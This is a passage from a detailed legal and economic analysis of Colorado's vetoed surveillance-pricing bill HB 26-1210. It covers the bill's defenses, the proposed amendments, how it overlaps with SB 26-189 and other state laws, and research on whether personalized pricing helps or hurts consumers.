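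If a court decided that the bill did apply, the hospital would struggle to defend itself. The wage defense requires a company to rely "solely" on data "specific to the individual worker," and a market rate consists of other people's pay. Section 6-1-1901(5)(b) might help the hospital because it excludes "compensation reviews" from individualized wage setting. But the clause then mentions activities "necessary to comply" with discrimination and pay equity laws, and a court might read those words as limiting which reviews are excluded.

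This is one of the better examples of overbreadth, because the hospital has done nothing the sponsors complained about. The conclusion changes if the software lowers the offer to $74,000 because the applicant has been out of work for six months. Her unemployment affects how badly she needs the job but has little to do with seniority or the tasks she would perform, so the bill would have banned the lower offer.

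Representative Ken DeGraaf's amendment, *HB1210_L.011* (2026), would have dealt with the benchmark problem. It would have let employers base pay on "geographic labor-market conditions," as well as merit, credentials and shift differentials, if they disclosed those factors on request. The House rejected it on March 26.

The bill would have caused less difficulty for sales commissions. It counted them as wages, and payroll software that tracks a salesperson's deals could have counted as a PWSA. But the wage defense specifically allowed the use of data about performance and "generation of new business." The employer would have had to explain in plain language what data it used and how, which a clear commission agreement already does.

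Even here, a court that read "solely" literally could deny the employer the defense. If the employer pays 5% in most sales territories and 7% where customers are scarce, the higher rate depends on data about the territory, which is not specific to the saleswoman. A court might instead decide that the territory rate is not individualized, since anyone who worked there would get it.

In the ride-hailing example above, software cut a driver's offer from $16 to $13 because he had accepted low offers before. The company's best argument, that accepting trips is part of his performance, was weak. But a platform can also use a driver's record of accepting and declining trips to give him work he prefers. For example, if he always turns down airport trips, the app might stop sending them to him. This could also be individualized wage setting, because task assignments could count as wages.

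Even if the driver were happy with the arrangement, the company would still have had to argue that his past choices were data about his tasks or performance, because the wage defense depended on what data the company used, not on whether he gained or lost. This parallels Polis's complaint about lower prices.

### What counts as "incidental"?

In his veto letter, quoted by Gizmodo, Polis wrote that the bill would "capture any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount." Section 6-1-1901(11) defines a substantial factor as "more than a de minimis or incidental factor." Taken literally, Polis's claim was wrong, because software that changed the price of a $20 box of diapers by one cent would have influenced the price, but the bill would not have covered it.

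A defender of the veto could reply that the threshold was still very low. Although a "substantial factor" ordinarily means an important one, the bill required only that a factor be slightly more than incidental and that it "inform" the price. Much ordinary business software falls between incidental and important, including a tool that takes 5% off for returning customers and possibly one that waives a $2 delivery fee for someone who has not ordered in a month.

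This reply is stronger because the company would have had to prove its defense. A restaurant with gold and silver tiers would probably have won an argument about "equal terms," but it would first have had to pay a lawyer, and it might have decided that the gold tier was not worth the risk.

Rebekah Hernandez of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce also said at the House hearing that the bill was so broad and vague that companies might eliminate their loyalty and discount programs, according to The Gazette.

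A store that gave teachers 10% off could have proved its defense by pointing to the sign at the checkout, so the burden of proof would have given it little reason to stop. The burden would have mattered much more for loyalty tiers and salary benchmarks, where the store or employer could not be sure how a court would read the clause.

Polis could have avoided the error by writing that the bill covered any technology that analyzed personal data and had *more* than an incidental influence on a price. That would still have described a broad law.

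### Why supporters wanted to ban some discounts

Supporters included discounts deliberately. In its March letter to the House committee, Consumer Reports (2026) defined surveillance pricing as using personal data to set a product's price or "determine the discount offered to a consumer." EPIC used an example about beer to explain to the Senate committee why discounts were included.

Suppose a store sells a six-pack for $5.99. It could use personal data to keep charging some customers $5.99 and charge others $7.99, which EPIC expected many people to consider unfair. Or it could raise the shelf price to $7.99 for everyone and send $2 coupons only to price-sensitive customers. The second method looks like a discount, but each customer pays the same as under the first.

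If 100 customers each buy one six-pack at $5.99, the store takes in $599. If it still charges the 60 who are sensitive to price $5.99 but charges the other 40 $7.99, it takes in $679. It takes in the same amount if it raises the shelf price to $7.99 and gives the 60 price-sensitive customers $2 coupons. Compared with the old price, the customers with coupons save nothing, and the other 40 pay $80 more in total.

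A law against individualized price increases would cover the first method but not the second. This gap is the best answer to Polis's objection that the bill would "punish differentially lower prices," because whether a price is lower depends on what it is compared with, and the store sets the shelf price.

EPIC also quoted marketing from Eagle Eye, which sells software for personalized promotions. The company says its product helps retailers avoid "over-discounting customers who would have purchased anyway" and rewarding people for what they would have done without a reward. EPIC called the result a "loyalty penalty," because a store has the least reason to send coupons to its most dependable customers.

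Eagle Eye's marketing copy fits poorly with Chamber of Progress's example of a grocery app that sends a family $2 off the cereal it buys every week, because Eagle Eye promises not to over-discount customers who will buy anyway. The store might still send the coupon if it feared losing the family to a competitor or hoped to sell them a second box. But marketing copy doesn't show how much any shopper pays, and a retailer could reasonably describe avoiding such discounts as not wasting money.

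Elsewhere in its letter, Chamber of Progress described the economics of targeting in much the same way, writing that it lets retailers reach deal-seekers, new customers and lapsed shoppers "without reducing revenue across every transaction." The two sides largely agreed on how these coupons work but disagreed about whether a store should be able to give some customers a discount and withhold it from others because they would probably pay full price.

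EPIC used the six-pack as an illustration and did not say that any store had done this. The scheme works only if the store can raise its shelf price without losing the other 40 customers to a competitor. If the store keeps the shelf price at $5.99 and sends some people a $1 coupon, nobody pays more than before. The bill treated both situations the same way, and outsiders usually cannot tell them apart.

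The bill did allow one version of the six-pack scheme. Under defense (IV), the store could have raised the shelf price to $7.99 and given $2 off to everyone with a loyalty card. Customers without a card would have paid more, but they could have read the sign and signed up. EPIC and the sponsors were willing to accept unequal prices if shoppers could see the rule and use it to get the lower price.

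### The opponents' best objections

Retailers' best objection was about the cost of giving everyone the same discount. Chamber of Progress gave the example of a new snack brand that sends coupons to people who buy similar snacks. If the brand can afford 1,000 coupons, sending them to likely buyers might win it several hundred new customers. But if it has to make the offer public, people who already buy the snack may use most of the coupons.

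The bill had no clause that resolved this objection. Defense (III)(A) would have allowed a public coupon, which the brand cannot afford. Chamber of Progress also described someone who sells handmade necklaces online and offers 10% off to a shopper who marked one as a favorite. This seller would have had to work out whether her discount involved a PWSA. If the marketplace's software chose the shopper and suggested the discount, she would probably have been using one. If she saw a list of people who liked the necklace and chose the discount herself, she could have argued that the software had not helped set the price.

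Many Coloradans seem to accept this kind of targeting. In an April 2026 Morning Consult survey of 525 Colorado adults, commissioned by Chamber of Progress, 70% preferred to have targeted discounts even if not everyone paid the same price. The question, as the letter describes it, left out how stores choose who gets the discount. The survey's better-known result, that 70% opposed a ban, is less useful because that question also covered student and senior prices, which defense (III)(B) protected.

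The Consumer Technology Association objected to listing acceptable discounts at all, arguing that lawmakers "cannot predict every current or future way" that businesses may use data to lower prices. This is a more general version of Polis's complaint about letting the state define legal discounts. The objection would be serious if the bill had protected only discounts for named groups such as teachers and students.

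But defense (III)(A) is a general rule. It covers a public discount for "all consumers who meet the publicly disclosed eligibility criteria," and it introduces its examples with the word "including." A store could have invented a new kind of discount and still qualified, if it published the terms and applied them equally. The clause would not have protected a discount that works only when the store keeps its criteria private. The association's objection is therefore more about whether private criteria are acceptable than about legislators' lack of foresight.

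The association also warned that restaurants could lose promotional partnerships. *HB1210_L.004* (Mabrey and Bacon, 2026) had partly dealt with this in March by defining loyalty programs to include benefits that a partner company provides. A restaurant could have offered 10% off to everyone in an airline's rewards program, but it could not have let the airline's software choose which members saw the offer.

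Lenders had a strong objection to the bill because they need personal data to estimate the risk of a loan. The Senate mostly accepted this objection, and Jodeh's *HB1210_L.040* added the exclusion for credit decisions that became section 6-1-1901(4)(c).

The exclusion was clumsily worded and left some gaps. Its opening words cover only the "true lender," yet its list begins with mortgage brokers, who usually arrange loans that others make. A court would probably have tried to give the reference to brokers some effect. An online loan company that was not one of the listed types would have had to rely on defense (I) and argue that borrowers who are more likely to default cost more to serve. That seems a reasonable reading of a clause about differences in cost, although its examples concern things like delivery distance.

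Travel sites would have faced some of the hardest problems, though none appears on the Colorado General Assembly's witness list for either hearing. Defense (II) would have let them pass on fares that rise as a plane fills up, and defense (IV) would have allowed a published discount for all members. Defense (III)(B) would even have allowed a hotel discount for "residents of a certain area."

Travel sites often display prices that other companies have set. Suppose an airline's software used a customer's browsing history to raise her fare by $30, and a booking site showed her the result. The bill banned using a PWSA's output "in determining a price offered to a consumer." The site could have argued that it only passed on the fare and did not determine it, though that argument would have been weaker if the site had added its own fee or discount. The bill had no clause on intermediaries, so sites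 would have had to rely on the word "determining," perhaps without knowing how the airline had calculated the fare.

Technology and business groups objected to the bill's definitions. The Colorado Chamber's *What We're Watching* (2026) warned in March that the rules on "automated decision systems" could apply to common tools in retail and service industries. The final text defined a PWSA more narrowly, which partly addressed this objection.

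The remaining complaint came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which wrote after the bill passed that the breadth of "surveillance data" made it hard for businesses to know what was permitted. The amendments did not fix this, because section 6-1-1901(8) kept its catch-all for personal traits, which seems to cover almost any fact about a person. A company would have had to assume that all its customer data counted and then look for a defense.

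NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, added in its *Testimony in Opposition to CO HB26-1210* (2026) that large per-transaction penalties, combined with private lawsuits, would encourage litigation over ordinary business conduct. The testimony addressed the bill as introduced. The House later removed the separate right to sue, but no clause reduced the Consumer Protection Act's penalties for companies that had made an honest mistake.

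### What narrower drafting would have let through

Legislators rejected several amendments that would have addressed some of these objections. Simpson's amendment on loyalty offers is the most appealing because it seems to require openness and equal treatment. Under it, a supermarket could have sent the cereal coupon to all members who met its criteria.

However, Simpson's wording required a store to disclose that it targeted offers but did not clearly require it to disclose the criteria. The store in EPIC's example could have written in its program terms that it chose offers "based on purchase history." It could then have raised the price of a six-pack to $7.99 and sent a $2 coupon to every member who had bought beer only on sale. All members who met that criterion would have received the same offer, so the amendment would have protected this scheme as well as the cereal coupon.

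*HB1210_L.012* (DeGraaf, 2026) would have gone further, banning a price based on surveillance data only if the data were unrelated to the transaction and the company used them mainly to exploit a consumer's vulnerability or impair her ability to make a voluntary, informed decision. It also expressly allowed prices based on purchase history, which would have protected nearly every coupon that retailers mentioned.

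The remaining ban would have covered little more than the sponsors' most dramatic example, an airline that raises a fare because someone has searched for funeral homes. The store could have charged the hurried parent $24 for diapers, because her searches were related to the product. The ride-hailing company could have added $3 for a rider who always accepts the first fare, because that habit is part of her purchase history. Even in the funeral case, someone would have had to prove the airline's main purpose.

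*HB1210_L.008* (DeGraaf, 2026) would instead have narrowed the definition of surveillance data to information that people had not volunteered and that the company did not reasonably need for the transaction. This would have settled the case of the student who shows a card. But a delivery app needs to know which trips a driver accepts, and a supermarket needs to know what is in a customer's basket to charge for it, so companies could have argued that they were free to reuse those records to set pay and prices.

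In *HB1210_L.019*, Simpson proposed limiting violations to knowing uses of surveillance data that caused "material economic harm" or were otherwise unfair or deceptive. Representative Chris Richardson (2026) had tried nearly the same limit in the House in *HB1210_L.006*. Simpson's version would also have protected a company from liability for "inadvertent or isolated" uses if it had reasonable compliance policies. That would have helped a small shop whose vendor used personal data without telling it.

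The harm test would not have clearly protected coupons, although it sounds close to what Polis wanted. Simpson defined harm partly as paying a materially different price from "similarly situated individuals." A customer who paid $7.99 for beer could have argued that she was similarly situated to a shopper who paid $5.99. The store could have answered that she was not, because she was less sensitive to price. If a court accepted that answer, a company could have cited its reason for charging a customer more as proof that it had not harmed her.

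Another possibility, not among these amendments, was a baseline rule under which a store could send any coupon if it had charged everyone the full shelf price for the previous 30 days. The abandoned-cart coupon, the snack coupon and the "we miss you" code would all have been legal. The rule would have stopped a store from raising the price of a six-pack and sending out selective coupons the same day, but not from raising the price and sending them a month later.

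The wage rule would have been easier to repair. DeGraaf's amendment allowed salary benchmarks, but it limited the ban to data unrelated to a worker's duties, qualifications, productivity or experience. A platform could have argued that a driver's record of accepting trips related to his productivity, and so kept offering him $13. Legislators could instead have added a short exclusion for market pay data about a job and its location, as long as the employer did not adjust the result using other data about the applicant. The hospital could then have offered the accountant $80,000, but it could not have used her unemployment to cut the offer to $74,000.

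## Did Colorado law already cover the problem?

Polis signed SB 26-189 only 19 days before the veto. He claimed it would bring transparency to unfair automated prices and wages. That is roughly true of salaries, rents and loans, but not of groceries, airfares or ride-hailing fares, and probably not of gig drivers' pay. Most of the complaints from HB 26-1210's sponsors were about these last four.

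Representative Jennifer Bacon was a lead sponsor of both bills (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), so she evidently did not think one made the other redundant.

### Seven kinds of decision

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, as enacted, regulates "automated decision-making technology," which it defines as technology that processes personal data and generates output, such as a score or a recommendation, that someone uses to make or assist a decision about an individual. Most software for individualizing prices and pay would fit this definition. But the law's main duties apply only when the output materially influences a "consequential decision," which must concern education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

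Shopping and travel are not on SB 26-189's list. If a store's software shows the hurried parent $24 for diapers instead of $20, the law does not require the store to tell her anything. It also does not apply to an airline that raises a fare because of a traveler's browsing history, or to the $3 that a ride-hailing app adds for a rider who always accepts the first fare. The sponsors also talked about medicine. Health care is on the list, but the law exempts most decisions by organizations subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA, which covers most pharmacies.

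Within the seven areas, a price can count as a consequential decision only if it is a "differentiated price" that is reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny someone's access, or otherwise fundamentally alter it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft of regulations under the act, suggested a lower bar than this wording seems to set. In one of its examples, a landlord's software sets a tenant's security deposit at $2,500 because she has little recent rental history. Other tenants with the same size of apartment paid between $1,500 and $2,500. In the department's view, the landlord would owe her an explanation.

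SB 26-189 and HB 26-1210 overlap only partly on prices. SB 26-189 covers loans, but HB 26-1210 excluded credit decisions by most licensed lenders. Both leave insurers largely to the same section of existing insurance law. The main prices that both might have covered are therefore rents, deposits and private school tuition. Even rent is doubtful, because HB 26-1210 protected people seeking "goods, services, money or credit," and a court might not have counted a lease as any of those.

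Polis could sign SB 26-189 without endangering the coupons he wanted to protect from HB 26-1210, because SB 26-189 does not apply to shops' prices and excludes advertising and marketing from its definition of a consequential decision.

SB 26-189 is harder to reconcile with the governor's complaint that HB 26-1210 covered technology with only an incidental influence on a price. Under SB 26-189, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" and affects the outcome, and incidental uses do not count. HB 26-1210's threshold was nearly the same. A governor could reasonably accept a low threshold for a duty to explain and reject it for a ban, but in that case he objected more to banning the practice than to how much influence the software had to have.

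### Why drivers probably fall outside it

SB 26-189 covers only employment that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship." Uber, Lyft and DoorDash treat their drivers as independent contractors. HB 26-1210 would have covered these drivers anyway, but SB 26-189 has no equivalent wording.

A driver could still argue that SB 26-189 covers him. Employment status under Colorado's wage law depends on how much control a company has over the work, and a contract that calls someone a contractor does not settle the matter. If the driver is an employee, the words "may create" support his argument. But he cannot bring the case himself, because only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. The attorney general would have to take on a dispute over his employment status before he could find out why an app offered him $13 for a trip instead of $16. Until then, the platforms will presumably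 act as if the law does not apply to trip offers.

The law does cover ordinary salaries, because it treats a decision about "compensation for" employment as consequential. In the earlier example, a hospital's software estimated an accountant's market pay at $80,000, then cut the offer to $74,000 because she had been out of work for six months. The hospital would have to give notice that it uses the software. The exemption for health-care organizations would not apply, because it does not extend to employment decisions.

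It is less certain that the hospital would also have to explain the $74,000, because that duty arises only after an "adverse outcome." One part of the definition covers decisions that "materially reduce" compensation. This clearly fits an employee whose pay the software cuts, but the accountant had no pay to reduce. The other part covers materially worse terms than similarly situated people get, if those terms are likely to limit or fundamentally alter an opportunity or the compensation for it. The hospital could say that she got the job, and that applicants who already have jobs are not similarly situated to her. She could answer that $6,000 a year is a bigger difference than the tenant's $1,000. She seems to have the better argument, though the employment examples in the draft rules dealt with interviews and a promotion, not pay.

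### An explanation, but no limit

If the accountant won that argument, she would first get a general notice that an automated system is involved, which the hospital could provide with a prominent link on its application page. Within 30 days of the decision, the hospital would have to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It would also have to tell her how to find out the software's name and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

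She would have learned more under the August draft of the rules. It required companies to give the principal reasons for an outcome, and a vague reference to internal policies was not enough. If a reason was an inference about the person, the company had to identify both the inference and the data behind it. In the department's example, an employer that rejected an applicant after inferring her socioeconomic status from her work history and location would have to say so. The accountant might then have read that the hospital offered her $74,000 because its software had inferred from a gap in her résumé that she would accept less. A company that could not explain how its software influenced the decision would have broken the law. The department revised the rules before adopting them in November, so the final requirements may differ.

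This overlaps with HB 26-1210, which would have made employers tell workers what data their pay software used and how. For tenants and borrowers, SB 26-189 goes further than the vetoed bill, which gave consumers no right to an explanation. But SB 26-189 lets a company withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so, and a company might well call its pay formula a trade secret.

The accountant could then have factual errors corrected, for example if the hospital's data showed her out of work for six months when it had been two. But the law does not require a company to correct "opinions, predictions, scores," so she could not make the hospital change its estimate of what she would accept. She could also ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to override the software, to the extent that a review is commercially reasonable. According to National Law Review's *Colorado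 Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules weigh the possible harm to the person against the cost, technical feasibility and available staff, and a company must support any refusal with specific evidence.

The reviewer could look at everything and still offer $74,000. SB 26-189 does not forbid an employer to pay someone less because she needs the job more, whereas HB 26-1210 would have made the lower offer illegal. Disclosure may still help her, because she could use the explanation to bargain, and some employers would rather drop a practice than describe it in a letter to an applicant. But a person with no other offers has little to bargain with, and software that estimates reservation wages is designed to find such people.

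### One enforcer, and a late start

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must notify a company of any fixable violation and allow 60 days to correct it, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. If the hospital had failed to explain its offer, it could correct the violation by sending the explanation. HB 26-1210 had no such grace period, and it would also have let district attorneys and injured people sue.

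SB 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, seven months after the veto, while HB 26-1210 would have taken effect in August 2026. A federal lawsuit by the AI developer xAI may further delay enforcement of SB 26-189. Under an order both sides agreed to, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion, and might not file. The department adopted the rules on November 19, so the deadline is around December 17.

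### Discrimination and privacy laws

The Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which Polis also cited, already applies to shops as well as employers. A supermarket whose software charged customers more because of their race would be violating it. SB 26-189 makes it somewhat easier to hold the right company responsible in such cases, because it divides fault between the software's maker and the firm that used it. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. However, Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that SB 26-189 replaced the 2024 AI law without keeping its duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

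The Anti-Discrimination Act protects only listed traits, such as race, sex, disability and religion. It does not cover urgently needing diapers, accepting low offers or having been out of work. The law might help with a practice like the Princeton Review's zip code prices, which were higher for many Asian customers. But a customer would have to prove discrimination based on race or ancestry, probably without seeing the company's formula. HB 26-1210 would have put more of the burden on the company.

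The Colorado Privacy Act lets consumers opt out of some profiling, but that right probably does not cover most differences in price. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, and consumers can opt out when a company uses it for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects." The act's list of such decisions includes access to essential goods and services, and diapers might qualify. But the decision has to result in "the provision or denial" of something, and a store that charges $24 is still selling the diapers. The act does not help workers either, because its profiling rules do not apply to employees, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) points out.

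Other parts of the Privacy Act let a shopper limit the data that pricing software can use. She can tell companies not to sell her data and ask a store to delete what it holds about her. This takes effort for every company she deals with, and the store can start a new profile on her next visit. If the store ignores her request, she cannot sue, because only the attorney general and district attorneys enforce the act.

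### Gouging, hidden fees and pay disclosures

Colorado law already bans the price gouging that Polis said he wanted to stop, but only during emergencies. House Bill 25-1010, which he signed in May 2025, lets the governor declare a disaster emergency because of a market disruption, such as a trade disruption, and clarifies what counts as gouging during the emergency. Colorado Legislative Council Staff note in *Prohibiting Price Gouging in Sales of Necessities* (2025) that complaints under the bill can arise only during a declared disaster.

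Since January 2026, House Bill 25-1090 has required sellers to disclose the total price, including mandatory fees, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Protections Against Deceptive Pricing Practices* (2025). A company that hides a fee owes the customer her actual losses plus 18% annual interest. The law helps shoppers compare stores, and it stops a store from advertising $20 and then adding a $4 fee for selected customers at checkout. But a store that openly shows one customer a total of $24 and another $18 still complies.

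Two Colorado acts from 2024, Senate Bill 24-75 for ride-hailing and House Bill 24-1129 for delivery, require apps to tell drivers what a job is expected to pay before they accept it. Ride-hailing drivers also learn what the passenger paid after each ride. A driver can see that the passenger paid $27 and he got $13, but not that a nearby driver was offered $16, or that his own record of accepting low-paying trips explains the difference.

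For salaries, Colorado's equal pay law comes closer to an existing ban. It requires employers to publish a pay range with each job posting and forbids them to base an applicant's wage on past pay. Past pay is an obvious clue to the lowest wage a person will accept, so Colorado had already outlawed one way of setting individualized wages for employees. The law does not forbid employers to use a gap in employment for the same purpose.

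Airfares are a special case because federal law has barred states since 1978 from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices. In 1992, the US Supreme Court relied on that law to stop state attorneys general from using consumer protection laws against airlines' fare advertisements. It would probably have kept Colorado from applying HB 26-1210 to airfares too, so the bill might not have covered even its sponsors' example of an airline that charges a mourner more.

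The table assumes that software used personal data to produce each offer.

| Offer | SB 26-189 | Other Colorado laws | HB 26-1210, if signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery price: $24 diapers for a hurried parent, $20 for others | Does not apply | The store must show the full price. Gouging rules apply only in a declared disaster, and discrimination law only to protected traits | Banned |
| Airfare: $30 more because of browsing history | Does not apply | Little effect, because federal law restricts state regulation of airline prices | Banned on paper, but federal law would probably have blocked enforcement |
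| Driver's pay offer: $13 instead of $16 because he accepted low offers before | Probably does not apply to contractors | The app must show the expected pay first, and what the passenger paid afterward | Probably banned |
| Salary offer: $74,000 instead of $80,000 because the applicant was out of work | Notice, and probably an explanation and a chance of human review, but the offer can stand | The employer must post a pay range and cannot rely on past pay or protected traits | Banned |

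## Would a ban leave shoppers and workers better or worse off?

Polis wrote in his veto letter that the state "should be championing, not deterring, opportunities for Coloradans to save money," Colorado Politics reported. He was surely right that a ban on individualized prices would end some discounts, but it would also end some increases. A store that can no longer show one shopper $18 and another $24 has to set one price for both, usually somewhere in between. Whether shoppers are better off depends on that price and on how many of them still buy.

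### Two markets with four buyers

The usual measure of how shoppers fare is consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Someone who would have paid up to $10 and pays $8 has a surplus of $2, and someone who doesn't buy has none.

Suppose a seller has four possible customers, who value an item at $10, $8, $5 and $3, and the item costs nothing to make. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most by charging $8, which brings in $16 from two buyers. (At $5 it would sell three items for $15, and at $3 it would sell four for $12.) The first buyer has a surplus of $2 and the second has none.

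Now suppose the seller's data only separate the top two customers from the bottom two. The seller still charges the top two $8, but it charges the bottom two $3, because two sales at $3 bring in more than one at $5. All four people buy, and consumer surplus doubles to $4. Polis's prediction holds in this market, since a ban would remove the $3 price and leave two people without the item.

In a second market, the four buyers value the item at $10, $5, $5 and $5. The seller's best uniform price is $5, everyone buys, and the first buyer's surplus is $5. If the seller can single her out, it charges her $10 and the others $5, and consumer surplus falls to zero. A ban here would save the first buyer $5 and leave the others unaffected.

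| Buyers' valuations | Prices | Number who buy | Seller's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $8, $5, $3 | $8 for everyone | 2 | $16 | $2 |
| $10, $8, $5, $3 | $8 for the top two, $3 for the bottom two | 4 | $22 | $4 |
| $10, $5, $5, $5 | $5 for everyone | 4 | $20 | $5 |
| $10, $5, $5, $5 | $10 for the first, $5 for the rest | 4 | $25 | $0 |

The result depends on the market and on how much the seller knows. If the seller in the first market could tell all four customers apart, it would charge them $10, $8, $5 and $3. All four would still buy, but none would have any surplus, so complete information would hurt these shoppers even though a little information helped them.

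*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) shows that when there is one seller, the split of gains between the seller and consumers depends on how the seller's data sort the customers. Any split is possible if consumer surplus isn't negative, the seller earns at least what its best uniform price would bring, and the total doesn't exceed the gains from making every sale in which the buyer values the product at more than it costs to supply.

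These limits explain why the two markets differ. If each of the four buyers stands for thousands of similar people, the seller can sort them in any proportion. In the first market, the valuations add up to $26 and the seller can always make $16, so every four shoppers could keep up to $10 between them. In the second, the valuations add up to $25 and the seller can always make $20, which leaves shoppers at most the $5 they already have. Everyone in that market was already buying at the uniform price, so the seller could use data only to take more from them. Even in the first market, the sorting that is best for shoppers would earn the seller no more than a uniform price, so the seller would have no reason to look for it.

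Legislators rarely know what data a company holds, so it would be useful to know in which markets more data always helps shoppers or always hurts them. *Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) considers a single seller that can never predict perfectly what a person will pay, and finds that such guarantees exist only under narrow conditions. In one family of markets, including those where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, more data always reduces both consumer surplus and total surplus. With some other patterns of demand more data always helps, and with many it can help or hurt.

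They separate three effects, which the diaper store can illustrate. Suppose its software correctly identifies two thirds of bargain hunters and two thirds of hurried parents, and mistakes the rest of each group for the other. First, some people in each group now pay less than before and others pay more. Second, the price cuts go mainly to the bargain hunters. Third, the cut may be larger or smaller than the increase. Shoppers as a group can therefore lose even though most of the people who needed a lower price got one.

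### Competition can reverse the result

These results all assume a single seller, but most stores have rivals. A standard model, which Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives applied to this question in 1988, puts two stores at opposite ends of a street. Say the street is a mile long, shoppers are spread evenly along it, and each would pay $10 to avoid walking a mile. If each store has to charge everyone the same price, both end up charging $10 above cost.

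If both stores know where everyone lives, they compete for each shopper separately. A woman who lives a quarter of a mile from the first store is half a mile farther from the second, and she would pay $5 to avoid the extra distance. The second store will cut its price to cost to win her, so the first can charge her only $5 above cost. A shopper next door to a store still pays $10 above cost, and one halfway between the stores pays only the cost. No shopper pays more than before, and both stores earn less.

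Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, found that this result may not hold for every shopper. If more people live near the middle of the street than at the ends, the stores compete harder and the uniform price falls below $10. A shopper next door to a store still pays $10 under individualized pricing, so she is worse off than under the uniform price. In general, individualized pricing benefits shoppers who see two products as close substitutes and hurts those who strongly prefer one.

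Whether individualized pricing helps shoppers as a group depends on how many would buy at a uniform price. If everyone would, individualized pricing raises consumer surplus and lowers profits, given a common assumption about how preferences vary. If enough people would buy nothing, the opposite happens. In Rhodes and Zhou's simulations with two firms, shoppers lost overall once the share who bought nothing passed roughly 18% to 29%, depending on how valuations varied. When costs are high, more shoppers find only one product worth buying, so its seller faces no competition for them and can charge each one the full amount the product is worth to them.

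A monopolist's data can hurt its customers most when everyone is already buying. If several well-informed sellers compete, customers have the most to gain in the same situation, because the firms can grow only by taking customers from each other.

CCIA, a technology trade association, applies this finding to groceries, which is a fair starting point because nearly everyone buys them. But Rhodes and Zhou also assume that every store knows each shopper's preferences perfectly. They find that when only some firms have the data, shoppers can do worse than if all or none of them did. That looks closer to the situation when a supermarket chain with millions of loyalty card records competes against a corner shop with none. Some shoppers may also have little choice of store, such as a parent who needs diapers at midnight when only one is open.

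Tekdir (2026), in *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers*, studies that parent's situation. Two firms share a market in which some buyers are captive, meaning they consider only one firm, while others compare both. At any given level of industry profit, consumers do worst when the firms can separate the two groups perfectly. Some companies have tried to sort people in roughly this way. According to LPE Project's *Surveillance Pricing*, Staples and Target experimented with charging more to customers close to their stores and far from competitors.

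Shared software could also weaken competition. Two stores that buy the same prediction tool will get the same predictions about a given shopper, so both may quote her a high price. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) shows that firms can benefit from such matching prices. It adds that they are unlikely to be breaking competition law if each chose the tool that worked best. The pricing vendors in the FTC's study had at least 250 clients between them, so rivals could well use the same one.

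Defenders of individualized pricing also point to airlines. Marketing professor Z. John Zhang told a US Senate subcommittee that average domestic fares had fallen by nearly 40% after inflation over three decades, while the industry's combined net profit from 1979 to 2024 was only $28 billion (*Written Testimony of Dr. Z. John Zhang*, 2026). He credits competition among airlines that charge passengers on the same flight different fares. But airlines have traditionally varied fares mostly by when people book, how full the plane is and what conditions come with the ticket. Colorado's bill had a defense for prices that change with timing and demand, so the airlines' record is weak evidence about the pricing it would have banned.

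Zhang also argued that only a monopoly with perfect information could use individualized pricing to profit at the expense of *all* consumers. That may be true, but an experiment at an American company showed that consumers can lose as a group even when many of them gain.

### What happened at ZipRecruiter

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports two experiments with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job applicants. The customers studied were small businesses, and the price was $99 a month when the study began.

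In the first experiment, in late summer 2015, the site randomly showed 7,867 new customers one of ten prices from $19 to $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 reduced sign-ups by only about a quarter, so the company had been charging far less than it could. The researchers then trained a model to predict how each business would respond to a price from details it had given the site, such as its state, the kind of job and whether the job came with medical insurance.

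The best uniform price in the model was $327. Individualized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. ZipRecruiter's managers said they would not charge more than $499, so the researchers also calculated results with that cap. The figures below are averages across all businesses that saw a price, whether or not they subscribed.

| Pricing | Share who subscribe | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
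|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform price ($327) | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Individualized, no cap | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Individualized, capped at $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Without the cap, individualized pricing raised revenue by 19% over the best uniform price. Serving another customer cost the company almost nothing, so nearly all of the increase was profit. About 63% of the businesses got a price below $327, but a minority faced increases large enough to outweigh everyone else's savings, and consumer surplus fell by 25%. That loss was about three times the company's gain, so total surplus fell too.

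Polis's prediction would have been half right at this company. A ban would have raised the price for most customers but left customers as a group with a third more surplus. With the $499 cap, personalized pricing reduced consumer surplus by only 2%, so a ban would have made almost no difference to customers as a group. The company still earned 8% more than with a uniform price, and total surplus rose slightly. Most of the harm came from the highest prices, which somewhat supports Polis's idea of targeting only "significantly higher" ones.

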